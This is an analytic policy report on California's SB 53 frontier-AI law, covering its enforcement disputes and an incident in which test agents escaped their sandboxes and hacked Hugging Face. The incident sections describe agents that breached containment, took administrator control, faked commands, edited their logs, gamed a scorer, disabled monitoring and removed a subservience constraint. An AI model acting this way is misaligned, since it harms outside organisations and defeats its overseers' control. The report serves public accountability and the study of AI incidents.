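California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to write and publish their own rules for managing severe risks, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules. This gives developers much more freedom than Cruise had, since Cruise had to report its crash on a form that a regulator had designed.

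### Who must publish what

The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 1047 used the same number. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after a model's main training run, so it captures some of the progress that o1 represented. It doesn't count the extra computing a model uses when it spends longer on a question. Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

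A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get round the company's controls. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and in which a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

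Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. For smaller frontier developers, the report is little more than a product description covering the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

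Some information goes only to the government. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, a narrow category that mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if it puts people in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these documents through records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about the reported incidents each year.

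### What California can fine

A large developer can face a fine for any of four failures:

- It doesn't publish or send a document that the law requires.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- It doesn't report a critical safety incident.
- It doesn't follow its own safety framework.

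SB 53 goes beyond information duties by penalising developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks, which makes those frameworks binding rules of conduct. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that a person will watch every test of a model that can break into computer systems. If it then runs such a test unattended, the state can fine it, even if it publishes a truthful account of what it did.

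But SB 53 doesn't require models to reach any particular level of safety. The developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and no official has to approve the framework or the model. In principle, a company could set a very lax threshold, describe it honestly and still comply. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said the law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

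Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty for each violation depends on how serious it is, up to a maximum of $1 million. The law doesn't set a daily rate like the one California's utilities commission applied to Cruise, or specify how to count violations, so a developer that left the same information out of three reports might face one fine or three. The difference hardly matters to the largest companies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, which works out to more than $1 million every half hour.

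New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It allows less time than SB 53 for reporting incidents and sets higher fines for repeated violations. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
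| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |

In the earlier model, with a 20% chance of discovery, New York's $3 million fine would make it worth reporting incidents that cost up to $750,000 to admit, compared with $250,000 under California's cap.

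### GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous safeguard

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by how dangerous their abilities are. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but was "activating the associated safeguards" anyway.

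The Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for models at this level. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. About a week after the release, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged deep in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

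OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and that the company had therefore complied. Nolan reported that OpenAI based this assessment on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and that it admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

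Several outside readers thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI should have either admitted it hadn't followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

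A court settling the dispute would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI couldn't escape a fine by showing that it had honestly misread its own rule. But if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, there would be no breach.

When a contract is ambiguous, courts often choose the reading that is worse for whoever wrote it, which gives the writer a reason to be clear. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks, so a developer with a vaguely worded framework can choose the convenient reading when it releases a model and defend that reading if anyone complains.

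The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models it used widely inside the company.

### The missing risk assessments for Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to serve as its framework under California law. It divides severe risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of ability for each category except harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that category "exploratory" and prefers to rely on measures such as monitoring after release. A model in the middle tier for loss of control, for example, can do long and complex work about as well as a human expert and reliably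 evade detection across a variety of tests.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the framework's highest level. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI had published no assessment of the danger its own recent incidents had made most prominent.

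The wording of the new framework gives OpenAI a possible defence. OpenAI committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Other passages are less qualified. OpenAI says that it reviews the risk tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and that it records its assessment results in a model report, which it identifies as the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

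SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of the tier assessments and their results if it carried them out; otherwise, it would have to explain why they weren't appropriate or practicable for models as capable as these. Its published cybersecurity and biology results might count as the summary for those two categories. OpenAI might also argue that its tests of whether a model can speed up AI research, which the Preparedness Framework does include, cover part of the loss-of-control category. It had no tiers to assign for manipulation, which isn't among the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk anyway.

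The Astra allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone can search a safety report for a tier, whereas the earlier dispute depended on the meaning of a sentence and on an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure well.

### What the Attorney General has done

Neither allegation has led to a known penalty. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In September, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) said that the office was investigating OpenAI's incidents and monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. To build up its expertise, the office also plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's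 *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, mainly over AI agents that had escaped from its tests. The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. However, two of the accusations closely resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that are illegal under other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could still support the case.

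The older laws are attractive to the state because SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI stop its risky activities, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

### Do fines make companies promise less?

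Fines large enough to make companies keep expensive safety promises will also discourage them from making those promises, unless the law sets a minimum for what they have to promise. Suppose a developer is considering whether to promise outside testing before every release. It thinks there is a 20% chance that keeping the promise will one day delay an important model, at a cost of $100 million. If the fine is $1 million, it would rather break the promise and pay, so making the promise costs it only $200,000 on average, plus any embarrassment. If the fine is $200 million, it would keep the promise, but the promise would then cost it $20 million on average, and it might decide not to make it.

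Anthropic's behaviour fits this prediction in one respect. Its original safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to specific precautions, or a pause, if its models became dangerous enough. Anthropic supported SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, this document defines tiers of risk but doesn't tie them to binding precautions. The detailed commitments stayed in the older policy, which California can't enforce as a framework under SB 53.

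OpenAI made a similar split in May. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document SB 53 requires, while the Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including where it goes "beyond current legal requirements". If OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex today, breaking the disputed rule in the Preparedness Framework would probably not violate the Frontier Governance Framework. The state could still fine OpenAI for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

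In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 is a weaker explanation for this, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said a pause would have been so costly that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Competition can evidently weaken promises even without fines. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

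The law may also have led OpenAI to promise more in one area. OpenAI's new framework covers loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't. OpenAI also wrote the new framework to satisfy European rules, so the California law can't be given all the credit. But when a law lists the subjects a framework must cover, a company can't leave out an awkward one, although it can still use cautious language.

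Companies also broke promises before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released one that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Under SB 53, a company could now be fined for breaking such a promise, though the fine might be small. But this breach was easy to see because xAI had given a number, and a company worried about fines will be tempted to set a vaguer limit, such as an "acceptable" rate of lying instead of 50%.

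Dean Ball, co-author of the paper on regulating companies rather than models, has defended the freedom that SB 53 gives developers. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. This is a good reason to keep detailed rules out of a statute, but a less persuasive one for letting each company decide how precise its own promises should be. A company can be precise about its own plans even when nobody knows the best standard for the industry.

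### How much the documents prove

Another criticism, from Stanford Law School (2025), is that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. An accurate description of a monitoring system that would miss most escapes would still comply. The August 2025 draft that Stanford analysed required audits by independent third parties. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each model.

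Auditors would have had trouble proving much anyway. In comments on a set of OpenAI policy proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology observes that third-party audits and comparable transparency reports rely on methods that don't exist yet. There is also no established supply of certified assessors. An auditor could still check simpler things, such as whether the company ran the tests it described and reported all the results.

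*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave companies' frameworks low scores shortly before SB 53 took effect. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks nobody had identified before. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure it. Their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research they still had to do.

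The assessment also found that, without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company was adapting its framework or weakening it. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring companies to publish and explain material changes, though it doesn't require the explanations to be good.

SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what that means and explains how in its own framework. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after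 the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that people had already been using 3.1 Pro through Deep Think for seven days without a report.

The Midas Project chose these cases because they looked like failures, so they don't show how good a typical report is. Incomplete reports can still be useful. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex partly because it had published the model's safety rating and admitted that its safeguards might appear to fall short.

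### Outside readers and inside witnesses

The Midas Project raised the GPT-5.3-Codex problem within about a week, so the chance that an outsider will notice a missing public assessment is probably close to 100%. A developer therefore mainly has to estimate the chance that the Attorney General will act. Proposition 65 lets private citizens sue, but under SB 53 a watchdog can only publish its complaint and hope that the state acts on it.

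Outsiders can't tell whether a company ran the tests it described, or whether it failed to send the state a confidential incident report. To detect such breaches, the state relies mostly on the company's employees or on state investigators. Before SB 53 passed, a developer could have used confidentiality agreements to discourage employees from talking.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting problems, or use contracts or policies to stop them from reporting. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague in a similar role who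 has the authority to investigate. Anthropic had argued that the law should explicitly prohibit both lying about compliance and punishing employees who raise concerns about violations.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report, and brief its directors and officers at least every quarter, excluding any who are accused.

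An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and may recover legal fees. The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Placing this burden on the company helps the employee considerably, because the company usually holds the records of why it dismissed someone.

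An engineer who builds models but has no responsibility for their risks doesn't get these protections. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but probably not for warning about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a developer could create a serious danger without violating the act.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they had violated its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this explanation and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.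 Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Even if the researchers' account is right, SB 53 may not help them much. Safety researchers could well count as employees responsible for managing these risks, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also raised their concerns with their managers or the Attorney General and could show that OpenAI fired them partly for doing so. Those concerns would also have to be about a violation or a catastrophic danger, rather than an ordinary disagreement about research.

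Developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators to check their safety claims, and those evaluators need staff to speak frankly with them. If an evaluator received incomplete information, SB 53 protects an employee who tells the Attorney General, provided the omission amounts to a violation or a serious enough danger, but not one who corrects the evaluator directly, which would often be quicker.

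## The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face: an incident below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and the state sued OpenAI less than four months later.

### Who knew what, and when

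OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents should have stayed in sandboxes, sealed environments without internet access. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a small part. OpenAI described the events in a technical report on 26 August.

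| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of a software service in the research network | OpenAI's incident responders knew, but their leaders didn't realise how much the agents were communicating |
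| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public knew about the attack, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's investigators to the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face knew |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone knew |

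OpenAI therefore had at least three warnings before the attack. After the third, it took the compromised service offline, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within two days the agents had found another way out. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

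Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. By the time the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI soon afterwards, whatever OpenAI did. In terms of the earlier model, the chance of discovery was close to 100%, so OpenAI had almost nothing to gain by staying silent. Its quick disclosure was still useful, but it is weak evidence of how a developer would treat an incident that nobody outside the company could trace.

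OpenAI also let two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate at the company for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. The most common reason they gave for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

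### Applying the definition

California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law and AI. An event has to fall into one of four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
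- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

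The three categories that require harm don't apply. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

The deception category is harder to rule out. METR found that some agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained at least one such fake. Agents also tried to edit the records of what they had done. But Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. It is unclear whether fooling a developer's scoring software counts as deceiving the developer, or whether a scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

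KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking against assigned targets.

Arnold and Llerena think the last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability could make an AI agent more dangerous, but so could most improvements in AI models, and this attack did limited damage, far short of mass deaths. On the other hand, the catastrophes SB 53 covers include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Hundreds of agents kept up such an attack for more than two days without OpenAI noticing, and they could have attacked a hospital instead. A court could accept either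 argument, because nobody has defined how large an increase in risk is "material".

The state sided with the narrower view. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office later added that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before METR's public evidence about deception came out, though the office may have had private briefings from OpenAI.

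At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the threshold is so high, a company's lack of incident reports doesn't show whether it is obeying the law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

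Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the deception category requires a company to know things it can usually learn only by investigating. The company has to decide whether a model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has increased, before it has to report the incident. They argue that incident reports should produce this information instead of depending on it.

Those questions can take a lot of work to answer. METR's investigation took six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 of free access to AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and it still left some questions open. OpenAI's first explanation, that its models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, also turned out to be incomplete. METR concluded that the main aim was to understand the scorer. A company that preferred not to report could put off such an investigation and truthfully say that it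 didn't know whether its model had been deceptive.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report loss of control and model theft even if no harm resulted. Companies would also have to report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures. Deception would be enough to make an event reportable, but events without deception could also qualify.

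People could still argue about what counts as "unexpected". A clearer rule would list events that an engineer can observe, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment, using a password that nobody gave it, or gaining administrator rights. OpenAI would then have had to report what its staff saw in May. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, that report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so if only the attack had been reportable, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

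A report in June might not have prevented the attack, because California's emergency office can't order a company to stop testing. But someone at OpenAI would have had to tell senior staff and the state what had happened. As at Boeing and Cruise, the people who needed the information didn't have it. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May, but in July the leaders of the company's incident response didn't know the board existed.

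On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI hadn't supported SB 53 until after Governor Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, found that history "a little funny" but welcomed the request. California's legislative session was almost over, so it wasn't clear that lawmakers had time to act.

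OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, because it includes the word "could", might also cover some near misses. But it seems to leave out agents that take over the developer's own systems, as they did in early July, or that switch off the developer's monitoring. Those events are probably the best warning that an agent may soon attack somebody else.

The duty to monitor is the strongest part of OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in at Hugging Face until its alert on 19 July, so even a wider duty to report could not have made it report the break-in before then. Arnold and Llerena also want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by assessing less.

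They also want officials to have the power to investigate. Existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, and nobody can know in advance which details of a serious incident will matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separating what a company reports from the records it keeps for investigators who ask. Those records would include an agent's written reasoning, which can help identify what went wrong. The first report would then be short enough to file while staff are still dealing with the incident.

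### The risk of too many reports

AI agents misbehave so often that a careless definition of an incident could produce more reports than the state can handle. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Arnold and Llerena cite its finding that models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every agent that faked a command during the ExploitGym tests counted as a separate incident, OpenAI would have had to file about 100 reports for those tests alone.

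The number of reports looks more manageable if companies report only losses of control and group related events together. California says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 such losses during testing. If five developers each reported 80 a year, the state would receive 400 reports, fewer than the EPA receives about chemicals in an average year and far fewer than NASA receives about aviation. The EPA still built up a large backlog, so even a few hundred reports need staff who can understand them. The number will rise as companies run more agents.

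METR recommends that companies log every incident but investigate only the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law could make the same distinction by requiring developers to report within days if an agent escaped containment or affected anyone outside the company. Developers could include a count of lesser incidents in the quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 already requires.

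Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters, and would let a state agency adjust the list of reportable events. Once people understand a kind of cheating, the hundredth report of it adds very little, so the agency could drop it from the list and add something new without waiting for legislators to amend the law.

### What OpenAI disclosed voluntarily

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, so the company decided what to publish. It still published a lot. Its technical report described how the agents got out, how the company detected them and which safeguards it had switched off. The report also revealed the unflattering warnings in May and June. These details answered several of the questions Arnold and Llerena had asked in July.

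OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), which makes it harder to judge whether they were under unusual pressure to cheat. METR agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, how well the company had investigated or its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it noted.

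Calvin told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". A government investigator could have asked who decided to continue the test on 27 June, and why.

OpenAI was slower to disclose some other incidents. In May its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Reuters revealed OpenAI's involvement only around the start of September. OpenAI then confirmed its role and said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

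On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains what kinds of misbehaviour it will disclose and what each report will contain. Alongside it, the company published six cases from the previous six months. One involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient", as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety problems. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October.

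The state's figure of more than 80 is over four times as high. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the difference. The state hasn't explained what it counts as a loss of control, several of the 80 may belong to one published case, and others may have been trivial. But outsiders can't check, because OpenAI wrote the criteria and applies them itself. They know the larger number only because a state with the power to demand answers was investigating the company.

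OpenAI's voluntary disclosure seems to have encouraged other companies to do the same. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes within days. Before that, as KQED observed, nobody could tell whether a developer that had disclosed no escapes had prevented them or kept them secret.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over both its conduct and the information it gave. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint also accuses it of misleading the public and thwarting the state's investigation. The state still has to prove these allegations.

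| What the state alleges | Conduct or information | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight | Conduct | Its controls balanced security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time |
| In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Conduct | With hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response |
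| It assured the public that it had robust monitoring and secure test environments when its safeguards were inadequate | Information | It takes misalignment seriously and has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it since the attack |
| It refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about | Information | It has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to |

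The claims about conduct will require a court to judge how securely a company should test a model that can hack. The court will have to make this judgment whether it applies California's unfair competition law or its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or interfere with the public. The state Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can reply that no developer had experienced anything like it.

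But the court could compare what OpenAI did with the company's own policies and the warnings its staff had received, so it wouldn't have to invent a standard from nothing. Unlike the fraud charge against Boeing, the claims about conduct also address what most people find alarming, that OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

A court would decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading by comparing its public statements with what its staff knew at the time. That is easier than setting a safety standard, but the evidence is in OpenAI's files. California says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the state may have had to sue partly to get the evidence it needs. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes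 the complaint's claim that the "true extent" of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

Refusing to answer a subpoena differs from breaking a duty to report. The Attorney General knew to ask about this incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI had said publicly that something was wrong, but nobody will send a subpoena about an incident that is still secret. The usual remedy for an inadequate answer is also a court order to produce the documents, so the company may lose little by delaying.

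The state and OpenAI also give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own security tool issued an alert on 19 July, and Hugging Face helped confirm the connection the next day. The difference matters because the state is using the delay as evidence of poor monitoring.

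The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if a court counted each customer who received a misleading assurance as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains about, and it wants a court to order OpenAI to change them. The order could cost OpenAI the most if it slowed the testing of new models.

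OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, and points out that it published a technical report, arranged an independent one, notified the affected organisations and created its disclosure framework. This doesn't rebut the claim that its testing was unsafe, since other companies could have been careless too, but it does raise a problem about who gets sued.

### Will companies disclose less after being sued?

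Officials began using OpenAI's disclosures against it within two weeks. On 4 August a group of State attorneys general (2026) wrote that, based on "facts already in the public record", OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and told it to preserve its documents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena that defined the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, it specified the post as it stood on 6 August, so later edits wouldn't change the subpoena's scope.

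California's complaint also draws on OpenAI's disclosures about other problems. Boone reports that it mentions the company's October announcement that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

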